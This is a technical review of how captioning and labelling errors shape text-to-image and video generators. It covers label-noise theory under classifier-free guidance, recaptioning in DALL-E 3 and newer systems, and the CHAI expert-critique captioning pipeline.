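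The cleanest evidence for video comes from *Moving Alphabet* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Meta, trained generators on clips of coloured letters moving across a black background. A program made the clips, so the researchers had a complete record of each one and could add errors to the captions or remove facts by exact amounts. Both made the generated videos much worse, and errors did more harm than omissions. Models trained on the damaged captions needed up to two to four times as much computing to reach the same validation loss. When the damage was moderate, later fine-tuning on a small set of clean captions recovered at most 55 per cent of the lost accuracy in drawing the letters. An annotator who isn't sure whether a shot is a dolly or a zoom should therefore probably leave the field blank.

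Two older experiments improved object placement in still images by changing the captions used for training. Salaberria, Azkune and colleagues suspected that generators misplace objects because captions rarely say where things are. In *Improving Explicit Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation through an Automatically Derived Dataset* (2024), they used a program to write captions with explicit spatial relations for existing images, then fine-tuned two Stable Diffusion models on them. Scores on a test of spatial relations rose by up to 9 points. *Getting it Right* (2024) found that such captions worked best when they made up half of the training set. When they made up a quarter, the model still made many spatial errors, and when they made up the whole set, it failed to draw some of the objects in the prompt. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 also had trouble with object placement, despite being trained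 on detailed captions.

### Why counting is harder to fix

Captions seem to affect counting too, but image generators can also fail at it when no labels are missing. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, found that Stable Diffusion 3 is better at drawing the right number of objects when LAION captions mention that number more often. They then trained small generators on computer-drawn scenes in which every picture had a correct and complete label. The models learned colours and positions with over 90 per cent accuracy, even when some values were much rarer than others. When counting up to ten, models trained on 2,000 pictures scored almost perfectly by memorising them. Counting failed with 10,000 and 50,000 pictures and recovered only with 100,000, whether or not each number was equally common. When the researchers fine-tuned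 Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 labelled pictures, it got better at positions and worse at counting.

Crowding may explain some of them. Suppose a picture has room for M separate objects and the generator places n of them at random, so that any that land in the same spot merge. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, show that the expected number of missing objects is then

n − M[1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ].

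With room for 200 objects, a request for 10 loses 0.2 objects on average and a request for 50 loses 5.7. A regular arrangement should reduce the loss. In their tests of nine systems, prompts for a grid scored 0.45, where 1 is a perfect count, compared with 0.31 for a scene and 0.32 for a random layout. Jeong and colleagues' small generators also counted much better when they learned from objects in fixed places. But crowding can't explain pictures with too many objects, and Wadhwa and colleagues don't present it as the only cause.

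When a prompt asks for more than about ten objects, the number may have no consistent effect on the picture. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, asked five open generators for up to 30 objects and had people count the results. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium typically drew between four and nine objects for any request from 12 to 30. Yue and Vance fine-tuned it on 1,653 of its own pictures of crowds, labelled with counts. When people counted the objects it drew, this version followed large numbers no better than one trained on the same labels in shuffled order. They tried only one way of fine-tuning, and another might work. When they started the generator from a noisy grid containing the right number of objects, it drew that number 59 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent from the prompt alone. As with the low camera, the model can produce the picture but the words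 don't select it, although here the extra training included the labels.

Generators also handle negation badly, and nobody has shown why. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with versions that ask for the lamp. On its measure of how much the negation changes the picture, open models scored below 0.04, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09. A better text encoder isn't enough to fix this. Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder trained to understand negation raised its accuracy only from 14.5 to 14.9 per cent (*NegT2IBench*, 2026). The obvious next experiment would be to train a generator on captions that say what is absent.

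### What newer generators owe to better descriptions

Newer generators count and place objects well when the request is simple. GenEval, a standard test from 2023, asks for two to four objects of one kind or for two objects in a given position, among other things. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image satisfied 96.7 per cent of GenEval's prompts when people checked the pictures. The paper's replacement test combines up to three kinds of objects with counts up to seven, and the best model, Qwen-Image, satisfied only 35.8 per cent of those prompts.

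Much of that drop occurs because each prompt contains between three and ten elements, and an image must get all of them right. Qwen-Image got 85.3 per cent of the individual elements right, so if its mistakes were independent, it would fully satisfy about 38 per cent of the prompts. But its mistakes are concentrated in the kinds of information that people tend to omit. It drew the right objects 99 per cent of the time and put them in the right relative positions 60 per cent of the time.

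*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested the latest models in October 2026 on 801 prompts chosen to be extremely difficult, such as one asking for 23 dice that add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator, fully satisfied 23.9 per cent of them, and GPT-Image-2.5 satisfied 14.9 per cent.

Part of the progress comes from having a language model rewrite and expand the prompt first, as FIBO requires. On GenEval, this raised the score of the generator Flux.1-dev from 73.1 to 95.3 per cent. On the GenOlympiad prompts, rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT-Image-2.5's score from 14.9 to 33.0 per cent overall and from 13.2 to 24.3 per cent on quantities, but its score on spatial tasks fell from 18.4 to 12.5 per cent. A rewritten prompt can state a camera height that the user forgot to mention, but the generator must already have learned from its training captions what the words mean.

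Scale also contributes through the language model that writes the prompt. Chen and colleagues trained their generator on captions with named fields, and found that it generally produced better pictures when a larger language model filled in the prompt's fields. Their finished system beat every open model they tested on almost every measure, and they credit both the more informative captions and the better prompts. For Gemini and GPT-Image, nobody outside the companies can separate the effect of better captions from that of scale.

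In GenOlympiad, the best results on quantities came from GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote a program to draw each picture. It fully satisfied 40.8 per cent of the quantity prompts, compared with 17.1 per cent for Nano Banana Pro, although its pictures were less attractive. A program can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times, so the count doesn't depend on how often caption writers mentioned counts.

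## What a model learns from a mistaken label

An annotator who calls a zoom a dolly does more harm than one who never mentions the camera. The generator learns from the wrong label just as it would from a correct one, while an omission leaves it with little to learn about the camera.

### The mixture behind a word

Let L be the label that annotators gave a clip, and let y be the property the clip really has. Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, show that a diffusion model trained in the ordinary way on such labels learns

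p(x|L) = Σ_y p(y|L) p(x|y).

Here p(y|L) is the share of clips labelled L that really have property y, and p(x|y) is the distribution of clips with that property. Someone who types L gets whatever the annotators called L, in the same proportions. The zoom/dolly class in AVE produced a similar mixture because its designers merged two movements. With a mistaken label, the list of labels is sound, but the annotators have misapplied it.

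Suppose a collection contains 400 dolly shots and 600 zooms. Annotators call 90 per cent of the dolly shots "dolly", but they also give that label to 30 per cent of the zooms:

| | Labelled "dolly" | Labelled "zoom" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly shots | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Zooms | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

A third of the clips labelled "dolly" are zooms, so a model prompted for a dolly shot should return a zoom about one time in three. If the same annotators labelled 100 times as many clips, the share would still be a third. Changing the mix of footage would help more. With 900 dolly shots, 100 zooms and the same error rates, only 30 of the 840 clips labelled "dolly" would be zooms, or 3.6 per cent.

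The model doesn't normally blend the two movements. At each step of diffusion, the network estimates the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the noisy clip would raise its probability fastest. Na and colleagues prove that the score for a mistaken label is a weighted average of the scores for the true properties:

∇ log pₜ(xₜ|L) = Σ_y p(y|L, xₜ) ∇ log pₜ(xₜ|y),

where xₜ is the clip at noise level t. When the clip is almost pure noise, it contains no clue about the movement, so the weights are the shares in the training data, two-thirds for the dolly and one-third for the zoom. As one movement emerges from the noise, its weight rises towards 1 and the other falls towards 0. The finished clip is usually a proper dolly shot or a proper zoom, and nothing about its quality warns the user that it is the wrong one.

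The mixture formula assumes that L depends on x only through y, which means that annotators are equally likely to write "dolly" on any zoom, whatever else it shows. In practice, they probably make this mistake more often when a plain background hides the lack of parallax. In that case, p(x|y, L) replaces p(x|y) in the formula, and the zooms the model generates for "dolly" will mostly have plain backgrounds.

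### What guidance does to the mistake

Developers often strengthen the effect of the prompt with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network estimates the score twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The sampler, the program that turns noise into a clip, then exaggerates the difference:

guided score = s(xₜ) + w [s(xₜ, L) − s(xₜ)].

When w is 1, this is ordinary sampling with a prompt, and larger values push the result further towards the prompt. In an idealised account, the finished clips follow a distribution proportional to

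p(x) p(L|x)^w,

where p(L|x) is the probability that annotators would give clip x the label L. Guidance therefore favours the clips that annotators were most likely to call "dolly".

In the example, that probability is 0.9 for a dolly shot and 0.3 for a zoom. With w = 3, the dolly shots have a total weight of 400 × 0.9³ = 291.6 and the zooms 600 × 0.3³ = 16.2. The share of zooms falls from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent.

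Guidance can also make the effect of mistaken labels worse. Suppose annotators think any smooth enlargement of the subject is a dolly shot. They label 95 per cent of the zooms "dolly", because most were filmed from a tripod, but only 60 per cent of the real dolly shots, because the others are bumpy. About 70 per cent of the "dolly" clips are then zooms, and guidance with w = 3 raises that share to 86 per cent.

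The table adds two other groups of annotators, all labelling the same 400 dolly shots and 600 zooms:

| Dolly shots called "dolly" | Zooms called "dolly" | Zooms returned, w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 33% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 80% | 57% | 51% | 45% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 95% | 70% | 86% | 94% |

Guidance helps whenever annotators are more likely to use the word for the right movement than for the wrong one. This can be true even when most of the clips given that label show the wrong movement, as in the second row, though the improvement is slow. In the third row, annotators call every shot in which the subject grows larger a dolly. Their labels don't distinguish the two movements, so there is no difference for guidance to amplify. In the last row, the annotators are confidently wrong, and guidance reinforces their mistake.

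These percentages come from an idealised formula that real samplers don't follow exactly. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (Luo, Yao and Li, 2026) explains two reasons. One, which applies even if the network estimates every score perfectly, is that the sampler combines the two scores separately at each noise level, and the combined steps generally don't lead to p(x) p(L|x)^w. In simple mixtures of bell curves, guidance can also shift the centre of each class and narrow its spread, which the calculation for dollies and zooms ignores.

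The other reason is that networks estimate scores imperfectly. Luo and colleagues separate the error into parts, one of which has no immediate effect on the distribution of samples in ordinary sampling. It moves probability around without changing how much there is in any one place, like stirring a drink that is already mixed. Guided samples follow a different distribution, in which this movement no longer cancels out. For one class of simple mixtures and one type of sampler, they prove that this part of the error eventually outweighs the rest as guidance grows stronger. They also cite a one-dimensional example in which, however small the errors are, strong enough guidance sends most samples outside the range of the data.

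A very high w may therefore produce a distorted clip instead of a more reliable dolly shot. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that guidance can increase classification confidence in simple mixtures, and a generator's classes are the ones its annotators used.

### Misused terms

When Cen and colleagues checked captions in existing video datasets, they found other film terms that untrained annotators misuse. Some label a full shot, which shows the whole subject, as a close-up, which shows only a small part of it. Others label any aerial shot, which is taken from high altitude, as a bird's-eye view, which looks straight down. A generator trained on these captions might produce an angled drone shot of a hillside when asked for a bird's-eye view.

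A misused term also takes examples away from the correct one. Cen and colleagues found annotators who described the distortion of a fisheye lens, which bends straight lines outwards, as a "circular" scene. A model trained on these labels gets those clips as examples of "circular" instead of "fisheye".

Some wrong labels are easy to spot because they contradict another label on the same video. Lin and colleagues found videos in AVE labelled both "static" and "pan", and a program could search for such pairs. But if a full shot is labelled "close-up", nothing else in its record may contradict the label, so someone who knows the term has to look at the shot to find the mistake.

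Experts and laypeople also use labels differently outside film. Music historians usually reserve "Classical" for European art music from about 1750 to 1820, such as Haydn's and Mozart's. Most listeners also use it for Bach, whom historians call Baroque, and Tchaikovsky, whom they call Romantic. A music generator trained on listeners' tags could reasonably return music like Tchaikovsky's for "classical". The broader meaning is well established, so the listeners' tags aren't wrong unless the labelling specification uses the historians' definition.

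Calling Shakespeare's language "Old English" is a clearer mistake. Scholars call it Early Modern English and use "Old English" for the language of *Beowulf*, which modern readers can't understand without study. Many people confuse the two. If annotators did the same, a text generator trained on their labels would learn to answer a request for Old English with "thou" and "doth".

Both cases come from ordinary usage, not from experiments that trained a generator on the lay labels, so their effect on real systems is a prediction. The effect could be small for a large language model, which is also trained on scholarship about *Beowulf*. A music generator that depends on a small set of listeners' tags has less other data to correct a mistaken label.

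The misused film terms have had no direct test either, since Cen and colleagues' fine-tuning of Wan2.2 did not isolate their effect.

### Stereotypes, cues and imitations

An annotator can know what a term means and still recognise only its most typical examples. Someone who associates Baroque music with brisk harpsichord pieces will label those correctly but may miss a slow lament for voice and lute. Every piece labelled "Baroque" is Baroque, so an audit of those pieces would find nothing wrong, but the generator still learns that the word means brisk harpsichord music. In the general formula, y is correct but p(x|y, L) covers only part of the style. Guidance would narrow the results further, because it favours the pieces that annotators were most likely to label. To find this problem, a team has to audit the pieces without the label.

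Annotators may also rely on a cue that often accompanies a style but isn't part of it. For example, they may identify bird's-eye views by altitude, since many are shot from drones. But a camera on a kitchen ceiling, pointed straight down at a table, also gives a bird's-eye view. An annotator who goes by altitude will miss the kitchen shot and include the hillside one.

Generators can learn a spurious cue even if every label is correct. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, note that ordinary training reproduces any association in the data between a label and other attributes. Models also tend to produce distorted outputs for combinations that are rare in the data. To correct this, they fine-tune an existing model using the weight p(label)/p(label|attribute), which is larger for rare combinations.

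Suppose 500 of 1,000 clips come from high altitude, and 400 of those are correctly labelled bird's-eye views, compared with 100 of the 500 low-altitude clips. The label has a probability of 0.5 overall, 0.8 at high altitude and 0.2 at low altitude. Each high-altitude bird's-eye clip therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each low-altitude one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Both groups of bird's-eye clips then count as 250 clips, and altitude no longer helps predict the label.

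This method gives more weight to low clips labelled as bird's-eye views, so it works only if the data includes such clips and someone has recorded the altitude. Sakurai and Yamanishi tested it on synthetic data and on two real datasets, none of which contained video. On the real data, classifiers trained on the generated examples had error rates that differed less between groups when the method was used.

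Imitation causes a different problem, because the annotator produces the example as well as the label. Asked for a passage in Shakespeare's style, someone might write "I goeth to the market", although the ending "-eth" belongs with "he" or "she". Someone asked to read a sentence angrily may just shout, and a speech generator trained on such recordings would have no examples of quiet anger. Relabelling can't supply the missing examples. A label such as "modern imitation of Shakespeare" would at best stop the passage from affecting requests for the real style.

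*Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour, 2026) distinguishes between a wrong label on a good example and a damaged example with a good label. In one test, adding heavy visual noise to 20 per cent of the training pictures raised the generator's FID, where lower is better, from 2.67 to 73.17. A method that gave less weight to pictures the model predicted badly brought the FID back down to 2.91. It worked because the noisy pictures were a minority and looked very different from the rest. Imitation also belongs with the damaged examples, but a fluent imitation of Shakespeare could be easier to predict than Shakespeare, so the same method might give it more weight.

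### Random noise in experiments

Researchers usually study label noise by changing correct labels on purpose. A standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. To create random noise, they replace a fixed share of the labels with labels chosen at random from the other nine classes. To create systematic noise, they replace labels with that of one similar class, so a mislabelled truck is always called an automobile.

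Chen, Dobbie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions*, report results for an ordinary diffusion model with up to 80 per cent random noise. They give FID for all the pictures together, and also the average of separate FIDs for each requested class:

| Labels replaced at random | FID, all pictures | FID, average by class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.92 | 10.23 |
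| 20% | 2.00 | 16.21 |
| 40% | 2.07 | 30.45 |
| 60% | 3.67 | 51.69 |
| 80% | 5.84 | 79.42 |

With 40 per cent of labels wrong, the pictures as a whole are nearly as realistic as before, though the FID by class has tripled. The model still produces good pictures of cats, ships and trucks, but they often don't match the class requested.

Kurucu and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the mixture formula. They trained generators by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns a path from noise to a picture. They then used a classifier-based score to measure how well the pictures matched the requested classes. The table compares this score, as a share of its value with clean labels, with the share of correctly labelled pictures in an average class:

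| Noise in the labels | Correct pictures under an average label | Score relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 80% | 79% |
| 40% random | 60% | 58% |
| 40% systematic | 83% | 85% |

The score falls almost exactly in line with the share of correct pictures, as the formula predicts. Part of this close fit may be luck, because the score isn't a simple count of matching pictures.

### Why systematic noise is harder to remove

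Systematic noise looks milder in that table only because of how the researchers apply it. They change labels in five of the ten classes, so a rate of 40 per cent affects 20 per cent of all labels. They relabel trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and they swap cats and dogs. The damage is also uneven, which an average over all ten classes hides. Every picture labelled "truck" does show a truck, while 40 per cent of the pictures labelled "cat" show dogs.

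Kurucu and colleagues made a fairer comparison in a simpler experiment. They trained generators on ten classes of points arranged in spirals, after changing 40 per cent of the labels in every class, either randomly to any other class or systematically to the neighbouring class. Without correction, the two kinds of noise did almost the same damage. The average distance from the correct distribution was 1.419 for random noise and 1.443 for systematic noise.

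The researchers then applied a correction during training. For each example, it compares the network's prediction error under the given label with its error under every alternative label. If an alternative gives a smaller error, the example gets less weight. The correction cut the distance by 87 per cent for random noise, to 0.188, but by only 42 per cent for systematic noise, to 0.832.

Randomly mislabelled points probably stand out because they are spread across many classes. If 40 per cent of the points under a label come from nine other classes, each class supplies only about 4 per cent, and the network doesn't learn to predict any of them well under that label. If all the mistakes come from one neighbouring class, the network learns to predict that class too, and the wrong points no longer stand out.

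The correction also worked better against random noise on CIFAR-10. With 40 per cent random noise, it removed about three-quarters of the increase in FID by class, compared with 43 per cent for systematic noise. But in the random case it also worsened FID for all pictures together, from 3.19 to 4.79.

The method developed by Chen, Dobbie and colleagues deals very well with moderate random noise. At first it replaces every picture's given label with the same blank one, then gradually fills in new labels from the network's own predictions as training proceeds. Networks tend to learn widespread patterns before they memorise exceptions, so the method stops updating the labels before the exceptions dominate. With 40 per cent random noise, it lowered the FID by class from 30.45 to 10.64, close to the 10.23 achieved with clean labels. At 80 per cent, the FID fell only from 79.42 to 68.39.

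Annotators who label zooms as "dolly" could make this approach fail even at moderate error rates. The subject grows larger in all the clips, and a network might learn that widespread pattern before it learns parallax.

### What helps when the confusion is known

A team can account for systematic labelling errors in training if it knows which classes annotators confuse, and how often. The method of Na and colleagues does this by reversing the weighted average of scores. When it trains on a clip labelled "dolly", it combines the network's predictions for "dolly" and "zoom", weighting each by the probability that the clip really shows that move. It then adjusts the network until this combination fits the data. If the confusion rates are right, the network's separate prediction for "dolly" comes to describe real dolly shots.

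In their main experiments, the researchers gave the method the true confusion rates. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 40 per cent systematic noise raised the FID by class, and the method removed 72 per cent of that increase. It removed only 21 per cent of the increase caused by random noise at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, the method worked better against random noise than against systematic noise. Systematic errors are therefore not always harder to correct, but correcting them depends on knowing what they are.

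Researchers can estimate the confusion rates from a small set of reliable labels. Na and colleagues tested this on Clothing-1M, a million clothing pictures from websites, where only about 62 per cent of the labels are correct. About 25,000 of the pictures also have clean labels, which the researchers used to work out how often each type of clothing was mislabelled as another. FID improved from 6.67 to 4.94, but a score for how well the generated pictures represented their classes rose only from 46.5 to 47.8 per cent.

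Kurucu and colleagues also tested their correction on real mistakes, using 50 classes from WebVision, whose labels come from the web. The correction used no clean labels for training and raised their score for matching the requested class from 0.35 to 0.54. FID by class improved less, from 65.1 to 60.1. Web labels probably contain both random and systematic errors, and these results don't show which kind the method removed.

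None of these experiments involved styles, camera movements or long captions. A program can try every alternative to a class such as "truck" because the list of classes is fixed, but a caption has no fixed list of alternatives. Kurucu and colleagues leave extending their method to more complex conditions for future work.

All the corrections also require some reason to trust the labels. Na and colleagues assume that a label is more likely to be right than wrong, and say that the data could not identify the true class without this assumption. The labels from the annotators who looked for smooth movement violate it. These annotators labelled 570 zooms and 240 dolly shots "dolly", and 160 dolly shots and 30 zooms "zoom". A method that compared the two labels would find that dolly shots fit better under "zoom". It would give less weight to the 240 correctly labelled dolly shots, and the generator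 would then return zooms for "dolly" even more often.

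## Labels drafted by models and checked by people

Developers who can't trust their labels can also replace them. In recaptioning, a captioning model writes new captions for a whole training set, and the generator learns from those. People still write the examples that the captioning model learns from.

### How a few captions spread

Recaptioning has four steps. People caption a small set of examples, developers fine-tune a captioner on them, the captioner describes everything in the collection, and a generator trains on the result. Let q(c|x) be the probability that the captioner writes caption c for clip x. A generator that fits its data exactly then learns

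p(x|c) = q(c|x) p(x) / Σₓ′ q(c|x′) p(x′),

where the sum runs over all clips. In effect, the generator runs the captioner backwards, so the captioner's mistakes now matter in the same way as an annotator's.

Recaptioning can remove mistakes as well as spread them. Suppose the human examples call 20 per cent of zooms "dolly", at random. The captioner can't tell which zooms the annotators got wrong, so if it always picks the likelier word, it will write "zoom" every time and the errors will disappear. If the annotators called 60 per cent of zooms "dolly", it will write "dolly" every time, and the generator will never see a zoom with the right label. The captioner acts like a majority vote that applies to the whole collection. (A captioner that picks words at random according to their probabilities would repeat the original error rates instead.)

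### DALL-E 3

The best-known early example is DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator from 2023. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues describe how they replaced most of the web text attached to its training images with captions written by a model. One photograph of a bathtub had come with the text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". Their first captioning model was trained on pictures and text of this kind, and it tended to leave out details, as the people who wrote the text had.

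After fine-tuning on a small set of captions that named only the main subject, the captioner described the photograph as "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". A separate version, fine-tuned on a small set of long captions that covered the background, visible text, style and colours, mentioned three lamps, a window and a potted plant, but it also called the bathroom luxurious and its atmosphere serene.

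Betker and colleagues then trained three otherwise identical generators on the same images. The first used the original captions, the second used 95 per cent short synthetic captions, and the third used 95 per cent descriptive synthetic captions. Each generator produced 50,000 images, and a CLIP model scored how well they matched their prompts. Both generators trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the first when the prompts were original captions, and much higher when the prompts were descriptive synthetic captions.

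The second test favours those generators, because the same captioner wrote the prompts and much of their training text. The first is fairer, but its CLIP scores would probably change little if a generator put every object in the wrong place. Kamath and colleagues found that OpenCLIP models barely respond to words such as "left of".

The remaining 5 per cent were original captions, kept to dilute the captioner's habits. A generator trained only on captions that begin with a space will work badly when a prompt doesn't, and the same can happen with capital letters, full stops or length. The researchers compared mixtures with 65, 80, 90 and 95 per cent descriptive captions. A higher share always gave better results, and they abandoned the 65 per cent mixture halfway through because it was far behind.

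DALL-E 3 used the 95 per cent mixture, and it followed prompts much better than DALL-E 2. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, a version of GPT-4 that could process images judged 70.4 per cent of DALL-E 3's pictures correct, compared with 49.0 per cent of DALL-E 2's. But DALL-E 3 also had many other improvements, and Betker and colleagues warn against crediting the captions alone.

"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" attributes two of DALL-E 3's weaknesses to the captioner, the model that described its training images. DALL-E 3 was unreliable when a prompt said "underneath" or "to the left of", and the captioner was unreliable about where objects were. The captioner also often made up a genus and species for botanical drawings, even when the name was written in the picture. It did much the same with birds, and DALL-E 3 was then poor at drawing plants and birds by name.

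They offered this explanation without testing it in isolation. Doing so would mean training the same generator on the same images with captions from two captioners, only one of which had learned to state positions correctly. Salaberria and colleagues and *Getting it Right* both improved object placement in other generators by changing only the captions used for fine-tuning. That comes close to such a test for placement, but neither study tested species names.

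A habit deliberately built into a captioner can spread to the image model in the same way. The team made sure that the captioner copied out prominent words in pictures, and DALL-E 3 could then write text when asked, though often with missing or extra letters. The team suspected that the text encoder caused those mistakes.

### What newer captioners still get wrong

Recaptioning is now routine. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes using the generated caption 80 per cent of the time when an image has both an original and a generated one, with short, medium and long versions equally likely. The captioner takes both the image and its original caption as input. The original caption could supply a species name that the captioner would otherwise have made up, but it could also lead the captioner to repeat a wrong one.

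*i1* (2026) trained an image generator and got better results with five generated captions per image than with one, especially when images were scarce. It also cropped each image before captioning it, because a caption of the full image may describe an object that cropping later removes, which teaches the generator to ignore part of the prompt.

In a small check for *Getting it Right*, three people reviewed captions for 100 images, and accuracy rose from 63 to 78 per cent when a larger model wrote them. Asking a second model to improve an existing caption is less reliable than using a better captioner. In *RICO*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) show an example in which GPT-4o rewrote a caption but kept its wrong count of buses. *Harnessing Caption Detailness for Data-Efficient Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) recommends making captions accurate before making them detailed.

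A few hundred human labels can help a great deal with a narrow task. *VIVECaption* (Ananth, Liu and Cai, 2026) describes work at Adobe on captions for *Sprite Fright*, an animated short film with seven main characters. Captioning models mixed the characters up, in one case describing Victoria in a frame that showed Ellie.

The researchers took 2,161 frames from the film, sorted them by appearance into 310 groups, and labelled the characters in one frame from each group by hand. They used 80 per cent of these labels to fine-tune a vision-language model that only names the characters. A second, larger model receives the names and writes the caption.

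| Size of the model that names characters | Mistakes per frame before | Mistakes per frame after | Caption score before | Caption score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 2.05 | 0.34 | – | – |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.87 | 0.21 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.50 | 0.23 | 6.82 | 7.26 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the captions out of 10 for 300 frames that nobody had labelled. Naming the characters correctly also improved other parts of the caption, such as the description of the action. However, the frames are only a quarter of a second apart, so many test frames probably look almost the same as labelled ones. Ananth and colleagues leave training a generator on the captions for future work.

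Errors spread further when several models work in sequence. *Reason or Recite* (Kulkarni, 2026) audited 44,040 machine-written annotations for 3,670 traffic-camera videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro described each video, and a second model turned the descriptions into questions, answers and written reasoning. The annotations were meant to teach another model to explain accidents.

In 10.1 per cent of the scene descriptions, the reasoning cited sources that the model being trained would never see, such as "the provided description". The model was supposed to learn to reason from the video, but these examples taught it to cite text it didn't have. Across all tasks the rate was only about 1 per cent. Both figures are minimums, because Kulkarni searched for particular phrases and would have missed reasoning that used the hidden text without mentioning it.

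Kulkarni also watched a small sample of the videos and found one where a whole family of questions assumed a collision that never happened. Each video has twelve annotations, all derived from the same description, so one invented collision can affect all twelve. The answers will then agree with one another, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

### How CHAI divides the work

The cycle of draft, critique and revision that Cen and colleagues use to correct captions is part of a longer process called CHAI, short for "critique-based human–AI oversight". It has five steps:

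1. Annotators label the clip using about 200 primitives, which add properties such as shot size and focus to CameraBench's camera movements.
2. A model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen2.5-VL-72B, uses the labels to draft five captions, covering the subject, scene, motion, spatial layout and camera.
3. An expert compares each draft with the clip and writes a critique that says what is wrong and how to fix it.
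4. The model revises the draft, and the expert amends the critique until the caption is accurate.
5. A reviewer checks the critique and the final caption, and corrects any mistakes that remain.

One draft described an aircraft that flew from left to right and produced a large white cloud. The expert replied that the aircraft flew from right to left and that the cloud was already there. In the final caption, the aircraft moves away from the cloud. The draft, critique and final caption form a "triplet". The project produced roughly 20,000 triplets, from five captions for each of about 4,000 videos, and set 5,000 of them aside for testing.

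People make most of the decisions about the camera in the first step, before a model has written anything. The camera drafts scored 4.4 out of 5 before any correction, the highest of the five types, even though camera movement is usually difficult for video models. The expert labels probably explain this. Drafts about spatial layout scored lowest, at 3.3, and often confused a person's left with the left of the frame.

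More than 600 people applied to work on the project. They took six rounds of exams on over 150 videos, and Cen and colleagues selected about 3 per cent of the applicants to write critiques. This fits the appendix, which reports that about 50 people labelled primitives, 20 of those moved up to captions, and the best eight became reviewers. Nearly all had worked in film, game design or a similar field. The main text describes a month of paid training, but the appendix says new annotators typically needed one and a half to three months to reach 90 per cent accuracy. It calls this training the project's largest cost.

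Annotators earned $30 for a set of ten videos. They lost up to $15 if their accuracy was low and gained $5 if it reached 90 per cent on every task. At the reported average of 15 minutes per video, that is $12 an hour, or $14 with the bonus, which is less than the $15 median in the American survey of data workers. (The project's annotators came from the United States and China.)

Reviewers earned $15 per set when the annotator had done well and up to $35 when the work was very poor, so they had a reason to look for errors. To discourage needless corrections, the scheme fined reviewers for wrong ones and let annotators appeal to the paper's authors.

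### What a second check added

Cen and colleagues tested how much critique quality matters by training the same captioning model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on different versions of the critiques. They used language models to damage the experts' critiques in three ways, and also tried critiques written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, without seeing the video | 10.9 | 44.5% |
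| Gemini, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% |
| Experts', with errors added | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Experts', with a correction removed | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Experts', without saying how to fix the problem | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Experts', before the reviewer's check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Experts', after the reviewer's check | 18.2 | 89.8% |

The caption score is BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of one to four words a caption shares with the project's final caption. Reward accuracy is how often the model gives a higher reward to a final caption than to its draft, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

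The reviewer's check raised the caption score by 3.4 points and reward accuracy by 16.7. These gains are surprisingly large because, according to the appendix, only 5 per cent of captions needed a second pass by a reviewer. A few bad critiques may do a lot of harm, or reviewers may also have made the critiques and captions more uniform. The test captions had passed the same check, so more uniform training data would raise the scores even if the captions were no more accurate.

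Saying what is wrong without saying how to fix it also lowered the scores. Cen and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the critiques in MM-RLHF, an earlier dataset of human feedback on answers about videos, had this fault. One said only that the colour of some trousers was wrong. CHAI's annotators can't easily leave out the correction, because the model needs it to revise the caption.

### From 4,000 videos to 150,000

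Cen and colleagues used their fine-tuned captioner on about 150,000 clips, averaging 4.6 seconds, from films, advertisements, music videos, games and other YouTube channels. The captioner's training triplets correspond to about 3,000 videos captioned by experts, so it captioned about 50 clips for each video the experts had captioned.

The video generator Wan2.2 accepts only about 400 words, so ChatGPT merged the five captions for each clip into one, with instructions to keep every detail and the exact wording. Three expert annotators then rated how well each version of Wan2.2 followed 200 prompts:

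| Version of Wan2.2 | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.23 ± 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned with captions from the untrained captioner | 3.64 ± 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned with captions from the trained captioner | 3.95 ± 0.45 |

Fine-tuning with ordinary captions accounts for 0.41 points of the improvement, and the better captions add another 0.31. If the ± figures are standard deviations across prompts, chance is unlikely to explain either step. So the expert labels improved the generator, but more than half of the total gain came without them.

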